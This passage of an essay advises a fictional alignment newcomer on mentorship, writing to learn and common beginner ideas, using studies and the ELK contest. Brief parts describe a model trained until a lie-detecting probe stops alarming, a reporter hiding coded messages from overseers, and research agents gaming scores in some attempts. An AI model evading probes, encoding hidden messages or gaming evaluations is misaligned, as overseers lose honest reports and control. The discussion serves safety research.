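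Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did better if they studied topics unlike their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. People who advise independence would most like to use this result. The estimated log odds of winning a prize were 1.5 lower for a protégé who wrote all of their papers with the mentor than for one who wrote none. If the log odds fall linearly with the share of papers written together, raising that share from 10% to 30% would cut the odds by about a quarter.

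But the matching doesn't rule out other explanations for this finding, because the researchers matched mentors and did not match protégés who left with protégés who stayed. Someone with plenty of ideas of her own is more likely to leave, and more likely to succeed wherever she works. Success also lowers the share of joint papers. A scientist who writes 10 papers with her mentor and 190 without him has a share of 5%, while one who writes the same 10 and only 10 more has a share of 50%. The analysis adjusts for citations and the number of co-authors, which may remove some of this effect but probably not all of it. Ma and colleagues also suggest that frequent joint papers may make a protégé look dependent, so that she loses credit even if her research is as good as anyone's.

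The finding also covers a whole career, so it doesn't show when Ines should leave. A protégé could follow her mentor for four years, work on something else for thirty, and count as highly independent. The results fit a long apprenticeship quite well. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi attributes the mentor's effect to tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by working together. It includes how a mentor comes up with research questions, which is close to what alignment researchers call research taste. Uzzi thinks this knowledge is most useful when the student applies it to a new topic of her own. The researchers did not measure tacit knowledge, though, so this is their interpretation.

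For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, while the students of the other mentors averaged 37. After that, the order reversed. Anyone who compared the two kinds of mentor after five years would have picked the one whose students were later cited less. Most people who judge newcomers to alignment have much less than five years of results to go on.

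Having a second mentor may matter as much as leaving the first. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor made more difference to their success than the doctoral one. But the study measured success by how many scientists a researcher went on to train per decade, which favours people who run large laboratories in established fields. This finding is also an association, but it suggests that Ines could learn from her interpretability mentor for a year or two and then from somebody in AI control, deferring a good deal to each.

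### Publishing with a former adviser

Computer science is closer to alignment than chemistry is. Ariel Rosenfeld had just started a university post in Israel when his department chair reprimanded him for still publishing with his doctoral adviser, saying it could harm his career. He could find no research that supported this, so he and a colleague studied the question. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) combined a publication database with a record of who supervised whom. They took 3,401 computer scientists who were still publishing at least five years after their doctorates and grouped them by how much they kept writing with their advisers.

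Rosenfeld and Maksimov found that about 57% of the computer scientists they studied stopped collaborating with their advisers almost at once, 34% tapered off over about five years, and 9% carried on. Those who stopped at once had an average h-index of 24 (24 papers with at least 24 citations each) and an average of 2,311 citations. The averages were 22 and 1,924 for those who tapered off, and 20 and 1,622 for those who carried on. This last group also had careers about 10% shorter, although their advisers were somewhat more successful. Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should be encouraged to stop collaborating with their advisers, the sooner the better.

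Their data don't support advice that firm. The people who stopped at once had already written half of their doctoral papers without their adviser, while those who carried on had written fewer than a third without theirs, so the two groups differed before they made the choice that is supposed to explain the difference. Rosenfeld and Maksimov argue that those who stopped at once and those who tapered off had equally successful advisers, and so were probably equally able. But an adviser's success is only a rough guide to a student's ability. Only 30 people in the data were still writing regularly with their advisers ten years on. One scientist they name as an example of this group has published almost 50 papers with his adviser and has been among the most cited researchers in the world since 2017.

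The chair's reprimand is a reason for caution. If hiring and promotion committees penalize people for writing with their advisers, stopping helps their careers whether or not it improves their work. Some alignment researchers face the same committees, but many work at AI companies and small non-profits, where people often publish with their managers for years. Joint authorship is also a poor measure of deference. Ines could write every paper with her mentor and argue with him over each one, or never write with him again and still believe everything he told her.

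Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data and their measure of success both exclude people who soon left research, which can reverse a conclusion. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025) reports that mentees from larger research groups outperform those from smaller groups if they stay in academia, but are less likely to stay. Mentees of more productive mentors are also less likely to stay. Suppose 40 of 100 mentees from large groups stay and write 30 good papers each, while 60 of 100 from small groups stay and write 24 each. Large groups look better if we compare only the mentees who stayed, but the 100 who started in small groups wrote 1,440 good papers in total, against 1,200 for the 100 who started in large groups.

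These figures are invented, and leaving academia is not necessarily a loss. The 2025 result is again only an association, since students choose their groups. In alignment it is also hard to say which outcome is bad, because these records count a doctoral student who leaves to do safety research at an AI company as a failure. Citations are a useful measure in other sciences because researchers there roughly agree on what good work is. In alignment, citations come largely from the same few hundred people whose judgment about agendas is in question, so a newcomer could collect many citations by joining a fad.

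### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) gives stronger causal evidence, though about whole subfields instead of individual careers. It identifies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while they were still doing research. It uses a search algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compares them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

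After the death, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. The affected and comparison subfields had followed similar paths before the death, and the main results hold for sudden deaths alone, which nobody could have planned for. A heart attack is unrelated to whether a subfield was about to become more popular, so the death very likely caused the change.

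The extra papers were unusually good, judged by citations. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the dead scientist. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the extra papers' authors were more likely to be new to the subfield.

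Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who had generally not used control of grants or journals to keep them out. If so, deference did harm by steering able people away from a subfield before they started work in it, even without a mentor asking them to defer. The same may happen when a newcomer decides against a project because a famous researcher has called that line of work hopeless. But entry was weaker where the dead scientist's close collaborators controlled funding or publication, so being independent-minded was not always enough.

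This supports the worry in Kitcher's and Zollman's models that a community can stay too long with its leaders' approach. But it doesn't show that the outsiders gained from entering, or that they would have done well as beginners. Most were scientists who already had training and results in another field. The closest match in alignment is probably a neuroscientist who moves into interpretability after ten years of recording from brains. He is also a newcomer, but he may have more to lose than Ines by adopting a mentor's whole approach, because he already has methods of his own to test against it.

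The fall in collaborators' papers after a scientist's death is a warning for apprentices. It doesn't prove that the collaborators couldn't think without the scientist, since some may have moved to other subfields and others may have lost money or equipment. Still, work that depends on one person stops easily, even while that person is alive. Anyone who had adopted Nanda's goal of complete reverse-engineering without learning his reasons, for instance, would have needed someone else to follow once he gave it up.

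Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently. Biomedical researchers cluster in thousands of small, fairly separate subfields, and the team chose this area partly because it has had a settled framework since the rise of molecular biology. When an outsider brought a new technique to an old question about yeast, other biologists could tell within a few years whether it worked. An outsider who brings a new agenda to alignment may wait much longer to find out, and a rise in citations would show only that other researchers had become interested.

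## Writing as a way to build a view

Nobody can yet tell Ines whether interpretability is worth doing, but she can find out whether she has her own answer by trying to write it down. Several people who advise newcomers recommend writing for this reason, and some experiments have tested whether it helps people learn.

### Guessing first, then reading

In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, describes how he forms detailed opinions on subjects he knew nothing about. He starts with a claim that would matter if it were true, and reads only a few of the best-known pieces for and against it. Then he writes down what he thinks and defends it as forcefully as he can, long before he is qualified to have an opinion. The defence usually fails almost at once. He lists its weak points, reads about the one most likely to change his mind, revises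 or reverses the claim, and repeats the process. Once he can't easily find more faults, he shows the draft to people he knows, then to experts and the public.

Karnofsky thinks that doing the reading first, as most people would, goes badly because a large question splits into dozens of smaller ones, and he could read about any of them forever. Writing down a claim shows him which ones matter. He once started from the claim that human life has got steadily better throughout history. When he wrote out his case, he saw that he had plenty of charts covering the last few centuries and very little on hunter-gatherers. Another chart would have taught him almost nothing, so he read about hunter-gatherers. Then he tried arguing the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that farming had ruined them. He now thinks both versions are wrong.

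In Nanda's shorter exercise, the newcomer sets a timer for an hour and writes out the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. If she runs out of things to say, she rereads the text, questions whatever seems confusing or dubious, and adds every counterargument she can think of. Nanda doesn't think this is enough by itself, and also suggests spending ten hours on a small piece of research and writing a blog post about it.

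Karnofsky warns that his method is exhausting. He often finishes reading thinking he knows his view, then finds he doesn't as soon as he starts to write. He can't predict when a project will end, and half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts anyway. Newcomers who, like Nanda, become anxious when people tell them to form a view would probably do better with the one-hour version, because it has a time limit.

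### Taking one claim apart

Ines sets her timer and writes, "Interpretability reduces risk from AI." The first paragraph comes easily because it is her mentor's explanation almost word for word. She gets stuck when she lists the steps that must hold for her own probe to prevent any harm and writes why she believes each one.

| Step | Her reason | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A future model will lie to its testers about something dangerous | A model with goals of its own might have a motive | The writers and former teachers who persuaded her |
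| 2. A lie leaves a pattern inside the model that a probe can detect | Her probe separates true statements from false ones | Her mentor's, that lies and false statements look alike inside a model |
| 3. A probe can still detect the pattern in much more capable models | She doubts it | Her mentor and his colleagues, who are more hopeful |
| 4. Developers will hold a model back because a probe raised an alarm | She had assumed it | Nobody's |
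| 5. Nothing simpler would have caught the lie | A model might leave the lie out of its written reasoning | Researchers whose papers she has skimmed |

Step 2 surprises her because she realizes that the model has never lied in any of her experiments. Her dataset contains false statements that she wrote and the model only read. She had worked on the probe for weeks without noticing this. Step 4 is a different kind of gap because she doesn't know whether anyone has thought about it. On the other steps she is deferring, so she knows whom to ask.

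Rough numbers can help her decide what to read next. Suppose a model lies about something dangerous, and she gives steps 2 to 5 chances of 80%, 30%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives a 6% chance that her probe makes the difference. If she became certain that step 2 holds, the figure would rise only to 7.5%. Certainty that step 3 holds would raise it to 20%, but reaching it would take many people years of research. Settling step 4 would raise the figure to 12% or lower it to zero, and she could learn a lot about that step in an afternoon by reading what AI companies have published about when they would delay a release. So she should probably start there.

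She made up the numbers, and interpretability could reduce risk in ways that don't involve lie detection, so the 6% isn't an estimate of what interpretability is worth. Even a 6% chance could justify the work if the harm were large enough.

Next she writes the best objection she can find. A developer who sees the probe raise an alarm may train the model until the alarm stops, and end up with a model that lies in a way the probe can't detect. She can't answer this, so she narrows her claim to say that probes can warn developers about lies as long as nobody has trained the model against the probes and the developers have agreed beforehand how they will respond to a warning. The narrower claim is less exciting, but it gives her an experiment to run, in which a model has a reason to lie and the probe plays no part in its training.

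The revised version still relies on other people's word in several places, and it would even after ten revisions. Nanda at first expected human-level AI because nature had produced intelligence, so people could too. Later he made an argument from computing power, using the size of the human brain to estimate that human-level AI was about 30 years away. But he believed computing power was the limiting factor partly because lots of smart people did.

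### Paraphrasing a researcher's view

Writing helps Ines check her own reasoning, but not whether she has understood her mentor's. To check his understanding of another researcher's view, Nanda mainly paraphrases their answers and asks for corrections. He usually starts by asking why, concretely, their research reduces existential risk from AI. He likes paraphrasing because correcting someone is much easier than teaching them, and because he finds it awkward to say confused things out loud, which helps him notice when he is confused. Once the researcher accepts his summary, he can compare their view with someone else's.

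He also asks which claims would make a researcher change direction if they were false. Some people work on a topic because they think it is the most important one, and others because it suits them or they enjoy it. Ines would learn little about the merits of interpretability by questioning someone who does it for fun.

When he can't summarise a conversation on the spot, Nanda suggests writing it up afterwards and sending it to the researcher for comments. Suppose Ines sends her mentor half a page saying that he wants a probe that could monitor a company's conversations for lies. He replies that he never expected that to work and wants a tool for auditing a single model before release. This two-minute correction changes step 4 of her argument, because the people who would have to act on an alarm are now those deciding on the release. It also means she can tolerate many more false alarms.

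Paraphrasing is an imperfect test of understanding, because a person can reorganise someone's sentences without being able to use the ideas. Hyvärinen's confident character, who knew all the jargon, could probably have written a summary that her teachers accepted, and a chatbot certainly could. A prediction is harder to fake. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, told participants at a writing residency in November 2025 that surprise is the mother of learning, and that they should constantly try to predict things. Before her next meeting with her mentor, Ines could write down what she expects him to say about a case they have never discussed, such as a probe that works on one language and fails on another. If he says something else, she has found a part of his view that she hasn't understood.

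### Evidence on writing to learn

*The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments, with 6,235 school pupils in total, on whether pupils learn a subject better when they write about it. Most compared classes that did some writing with classes that did none, and the rest compared more writing with less. The tasks ranged from brief notes to written arguments.

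Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review from the Technical University of Munich, reports that pupils who wrote did better than those who didn't by 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41). An average pupil who wrote would therefore score above about 62% of those who didn't. The children who heard the light-bulb lecture before trying problems gained more, about half a standard deviation, but the writing effect rests on many more studies and was almost the same in mathematics, science and social studies.

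In 18% of the studies, the pupils who wrote learned less, according to The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class*, and Graham and his colleagues couldn't find out why. Chance probably explains some of these results. If writing always helped by 0.30 standard deviations, around 6% of studies with about 111 pupils, the average size, would still show a loss, as would about a quarter of studies with 20 pupils, the smallest size in the review. But 18% is high enough to suggest that some of the writing tasks did get in the way of learning, and Graham and his colleagues wondered whether teachers had designed them badly.

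Among the types of writing in Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), arguing for a claim had the largest estimated effect, at 0.42. It is also the closest to what Ines is doing. But only seven studies tested it, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.67, so it may be no better than the other types.

One of the 56 studies is an example of the better tasks. Over six weeks, 73 pupils aged about 15 wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger students. Two of the four classes then wrote a newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the other two did worksheets and copied from the board. The groups did equally well on a test after the first article. Those who wrote the second article were 0.70 standard deviations ahead afterwards and 1.09 ahead eight weeks later. With only two classes per group, a better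 teacher or a livelier class could explain part of this difference. Still, it fits Karnofsky's experience that most of the benefit comes from writing about the same thing again.

All of this evidence is about schoolchildren learning things their teachers already knew. Like the light-bulb experiments, it is more useful for deciding how Ines should learn about probes than how she should choose a research agenda.

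### Writing and coding with an AI assistant

A chatbot could write Ines's hour-long case for her in a few seconds. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how this kind of help affects the writer. In three sessions, 54 people in three equal groups wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and interviewed the participants afterwards. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. Education Week (2025) reported that 83% of them (15 of 18) couldn't quote from what they had just written, compared with 11% (2 of 18) in each of the other groups.

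The study's brain results don't help Ines much. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the study needed about 159 participants, and they couldn't tell how the team had corrected for running so many statistical tests on the brain recordings. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can also mean that someone is thinking inefficiently or is overwhelmed.

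The quoting result is too large to be a fluke of a small sample, but it is easy to overinterpret. Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting a sentence shows whether someone understood the essay. The researchers who ran the study also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better measure, but didn't report the answers. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no tools, so the problem doesn't seem to come from outside help in general.

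A randomised experiment on programmers is closer to Ines's daily work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%, PPC Land reported. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01), and it was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 without it did not.

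Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
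| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those who had no AI. Asking questions may have protected their learning, but these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working. Someone curious enough to ask how the library works might have scored well under any conditions. The random assignment shows only that having the assistant lowered scores on average.

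The developers without AI made a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by solving these errors. That would explain why the largest gap was in debugging. Ines found the geography problem in her data the same way. But the experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant that people had to type questions into. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less from the user, to harm learning more. They also didn't compare the assistant with a human helper, so they can't tell whether a mentor who hands over working code would be better.

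*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48% of those with it. The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain some of their advantage. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that refused to give complete solutions, or a learning tool that had the same restriction but let people run and debug code. The learning tool produced the largest gains. Its makers ran the study, and each group had fewer than 20 people, but the result fits the idea that learners lose most when AI gives them the finished answer.

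Ines should write her own first draft, then ask a model for the strongest objections to it. A good model will probably find some she missed, and she can judge them because she knows her own argument. If she starts with the model's case, she has nothing to compare it with. Some newcomers submit whole research proposals written that way. She shouldn't count on growing out of the habit, because *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that more senior students were not more careful users of AI. It raises the possibility of a cycle in which people hand over their thinking, get worse at it, and so need to hand over more.

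### Whether to publish

Someone who publishes early may find it hard to change her mind. If Ines posts an essay arguing that probes will catch deceptive models, people will introduce her as the person who thinks that, and she will have a reason to defend the claim even after she stops finding it convincing. Karnofsky says that even in a private investigation, one of the hard parts is resisting the temptation to keep defending his current view. He deliberately switches sides, and he treats publication as a request for other people to find the faults he no longer can. Ines could make the same request at the top of her essay and give her odds that its main claim is true. That makes it easier to back down later, though readers may remember the title better than the odds.

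Public writing also rewards novelty. Karnofsky notes that when his work ends in agreement with the experts, people tell him they had already assumed as much. Suppose Ines investigates ten questions, agrees with the experts on five, and disagrees on the other five. The experts are right about all of the first five and four of the second five, so Ines is right about six of the ten. If she publishes only the disagreements, because nobody would read the rest, she is right about one of the five she publishes, and readers get a worse picture of the field than if she had published nothing. Newcomers have an extra reason to publish only their disagreements when a public post helps them get a place or a grant.

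Stating her uncertainty helps, but it doesn't change which essays she chooses to publish. She could avoid this problem by publishing useful pieces that aren't original. Nanda would like more people to write up their conversations with him and send him the result, which he thinks could be worth publishing. A page on why her mentor works on probes, with his corrections, would be accurate and probably new to most readers, and she could write it without an opinion of her own.

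The other objection is that talking teaches faster. When Ines says something wrong in conversation, her mentor can stop her in seconds, whereas a blog post may get no reply. The evidence that talking helps is decent. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a research review, reports that students who learn through structured argument often understand a subject better than comparison groups, perhaps because they have to justify their claims and hear other people's reasons. *Deliberative Teaching as an Emergent Field* describes British studies in which children who learned to challenge one another's ideas constructively improved in mathematics and science. Neither compares talking with writing, so they don't show which teaches faster.

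Writing and conversation work well together for Ines because her mentor has so little time. Explaining her five steps aloud could take up most of their weekly hour. If she sends them the day before, he can read them in five minutes and spend the hour on step 3, where they disagree. Karnofsky also allows a conversation in place of the first written draft, with someone who isn't too intimidating. For Ines, that could be another fellow.

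She would lose little by keeping the early drafts private. The pupils in Graham's studies were writing for class, and their teachers often responded only to the ideas, not the writing, so the measured benefit doesn't depend on having an audience. But she would miss criticism from people who know things her mentor doesn't. That criticism matters more in alignment than in a school science lesson, because other people's objections are the main test her larger claims will get. She could sensibly show the draft to another fellow, then to her mentor, and publish it once neither can easily find something wrong.

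## What newcomers propose on their own

Ines built her argument about probes on her mentor's explanation. Other newcomers arrive with their own plans for making advanced AI safe, and experienced researchers who have read many of these plans report that most are similar.

John Wentworth wrote *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) after a summer training about a dozen people at MATS. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI", such as an AI that interprets another model's internals, looks for flaws in another AI's plans, or helps design a safe system. People who know the standard arguments less well tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. People who like theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers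 what a person wants from what they do. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of this.

He also guessed that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He called all of this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions" and said he had very limited data for the five-year estimate. That estimate also depends on his standard for useful work, by which someone who spent five years getting better at training AI assistants might have made no progress.

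Wentworth was answering people who wanted funders to support nearly everyone willing to try, as venture capitalists support many start-ups in the hope that one succeeds. That works only if the bets are largely independent. Suppose a funder pays 20 newcomers, each with a 5% chance of finding something valuable. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If 15 of them have the same idea and succeed or fail together, it falls to 26%. The true figure is probably in between, because 15 people who start from the same idea won't all do the same work. Wentworth wanted funders to pay for getting these people past their first idea, rather than turn them away or hope that it would happen as a side effect of research.

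### A contest with 197 entries

A contest in early 2022 provides better evidence that people repeat one another's ideas. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for progress on a single problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had explained the problem with a story about an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for people to follow. A model inside the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks as good on camera as a plan that stops the thief. The model presumably knows about the swap in some sense, since it had to account for the swap to predict the video. The problem is how to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers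 questions, to tell people what the model knows.

The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. An earlier alignment prize drew 99 entries over four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to LessWrong. The ELK organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. They could sort about 90% of the proposals into fewer than 20 families, and they had already considered most of the approaches. They wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

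An entry won a prize if the organisers thought it dealt with every counterexample they had listed, and about one in six won. The organisers then described a new counterexample to each family of winning entries. They list 16 winning people or teams under a single idea, rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. They objected that the reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what happens on the far side of the moon, by giving whichever answers pass the most information to the other AI.

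The contest doesn't confirm Wentworth's 75%. The organisers say many entries relied on AI assistants but give no number. The entrants all worked from the same long report, which would push anyone towards similar answers, and some weren't newcomers. Karnofsky, whose method of learning by writing Ines borrowed, is among the winners in two families. If experienced people converge as well, some of the repetition comes from the problem rather than inexperience.

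### Breaking a proposal

Christiano and colleagues work on such problems by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an AI, and the breaker describes a situation in which that method would fail. The situation has to be possible and consistent, but it needn't be likely. If the builder can't show that it makes no sense, she has to change her proposal. Both players work on paper, so a round can take minutes.

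Suppose Ines plays the builder against another fellow. She proposes training on human approval, one of the ideas on Wentworth's list, where training reinforces whatever AI behavior people rate highly. The other fellow brings up the vault. People can rate only what they see, so the training rewards a convincing fake diamond as much as a real one.

Ines proposes having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes in advance, so the AI can't influence the raters. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* concludes that this fix only moves the problem to a second model, which the developers need to extend the ratings to new situations. The AI will learn to find actions that this second model overrates.

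Next she proposes asking the AI directly. The developers train a reporter on questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using only cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. The other fellow points out that two different reporters would get a perfect score. One reports what the model knows, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such cases. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point, that such training gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is the truth.

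So Ines adds training cases in which people are fooled. A trusted person will operate the vault, try to trick the others, and record what really happened. The person trying to break her proposal needs longer this time. The operator might know of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, while a watcher would think to check only three. But a reporter could imitate a thorough watcher who checks all hundred. It would get every training case right and still miss a trick based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

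Finally, Ines suggests that AI assistants could teach people about transistors, so that people can label those cases too. She has now come up with "train an AI to help" by herself. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest, and still find a counterexample. Training a model to make good predictions may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain them to people. They compare a program that predicts how a protein folds with one that can explain why. Developers might therefore have an AI that has learned about the trick long before they can train the assistants that would explain it.

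Ines could have read most of these moves in the report, but she would have seen each counterexample before believing in the proposal it defeats, and she wouldn't have noticed how convincing her own repairs seemed. She also practises finding objections, which she will need when she has an idea nobody has written about. Wentworth thinks newcomers often answer an objection by saying that the particular failure isn't very likely, without asking what other failures it resembles. In her first rounds, Ines fixed only the problem the other fellow had shown her. By the last round, she could see that every repair still depended on people judging something they couldn't see or understand.

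Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to generalise much further than feels safe. When a proposal fails, they should state a rule such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to find an exception.

Nobody seems to have compared people who play this game with people who only read the report, and the classroom evidence on trying before being taught is mixed. A newcomer who only played the game might also conclude that no idea is worth trying, since the breaker can win with an improbable story. Christiano and colleagues accept such a strict test because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. They also hope to work faster with simplified cases than with messy experiments.

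### Three years in a summer

Wentworth's summer training consisted largely of exercises like this. Participants worked in teams to find holes in plans, and he encouraged them to change projects, which most did several times. They spent two days practising predicting what he would say about an idea, so they could consult an imagined Wentworth later, and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. He estimated that the programme saved the median participant about three of the five years, because their project ideas seemed about as good as those of someone three years further along.

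He both taught the participants and judged their ideas, and he had no comparison group. They had also spent two days learning to predict his objections, so their ideas would probably have looked better to him even if they hadn't otherwise improved. People plausibly give up weak ideas sooner when others attack them, but a funder can learn very little from the three-year figure.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that the most important part of the exercise might be keeping the imagined advisers separate from one's own thinking. He thought too many people had already trained an imagined Yudkowsky, which pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts and had probably harmed alignment research on average. Wentworth answered that he had framed the exercise as building an adviser so that participants could keep his views separate from their own. Several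 times he disagreed with a participant, who replied that the imagined Wentworth had just raised the same objection. The participant could therefore predict his view without holding it, which is some evidence for his method. But it doesn't fully answer Kulveit, because a person can reject an adviser's conclusions and still accept his idea of which questions matter.

Another commenter, Radford Neal, asked what happens when the standard objection to an idea is wrong. A newcomer who reads the objection in a paper may keep trying to make the idea work and find the mistake, but she is less likely to persist if her mentor dismisses the idea in person. Wentworth replied that he gives his mentees very little feedback on the content of their ideas because he doesn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He thinks newcomers should look for flaws in their ideas with their peers.

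This is a different kind of apprenticeship from the one Nanda recommends, and Wentworth also has doubts about joining a group with a single agenda. He expected people to mature more slowly if they concentrated on the technical details of one approach and rarely argued with anyone who had very different views. In 2022 he guessed that this was more of a problem at OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, than at DeepMind, where he understood that researchers held more varied views. Ines can easily reduce this risk by having lunch with fellows who work on other agendas.

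### Whether the ideas were bad

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the label "bad ideas". He replied to Wentworth that the ideas were reasonable directions to work in, though nobody yet knew how to make them work. He objected that they were "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than ideas for solving alignment. Another reader, Nicholas Kross, recognised his own mistake in this. For example, "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a research topic. To turn it into a proposal, Ines would need to say what data she would train the AI on, which flaws she expects it to find, and how she would know that it had missed one.

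By 2026 the most common of these topics had become an active area of research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. The study behind it, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

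Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten common failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). In each run, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on one failure in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score based on three to five benchmarks, shared the result with the other agents, and started again. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and another AI read their code to enforce this. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure secret from the agents.

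The agents' top-scoring method for each of the ten failures improved the model's result on the secret benchmark. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared them with 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

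There are several reasons to discount the comparison:

- The people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest.
- The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.
- The check for lost abilities was loose. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They passed because the test was too small to tell such a drop from chance.
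- The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The study is discouraging for anyone who hopes to contribute mainly by having ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people. But the agents weren't very original either. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, so they converged even more than Wentworth's newcomers. When the researchers made two agents propose more unusual methods, one did much better in simulated conversations and the other did worse.

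A separate test came closer to what newcomers usually have in mind, an AI that helps align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

These results show that "train an AI to help" was worth pursuing, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. They don't resolve the counterexample from Ines's last round. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as the kind of task where measurement is hard. They cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may not notice their errors. Chen and colleagues also warn that some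 failures have no benchmark yet, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the evaluation.

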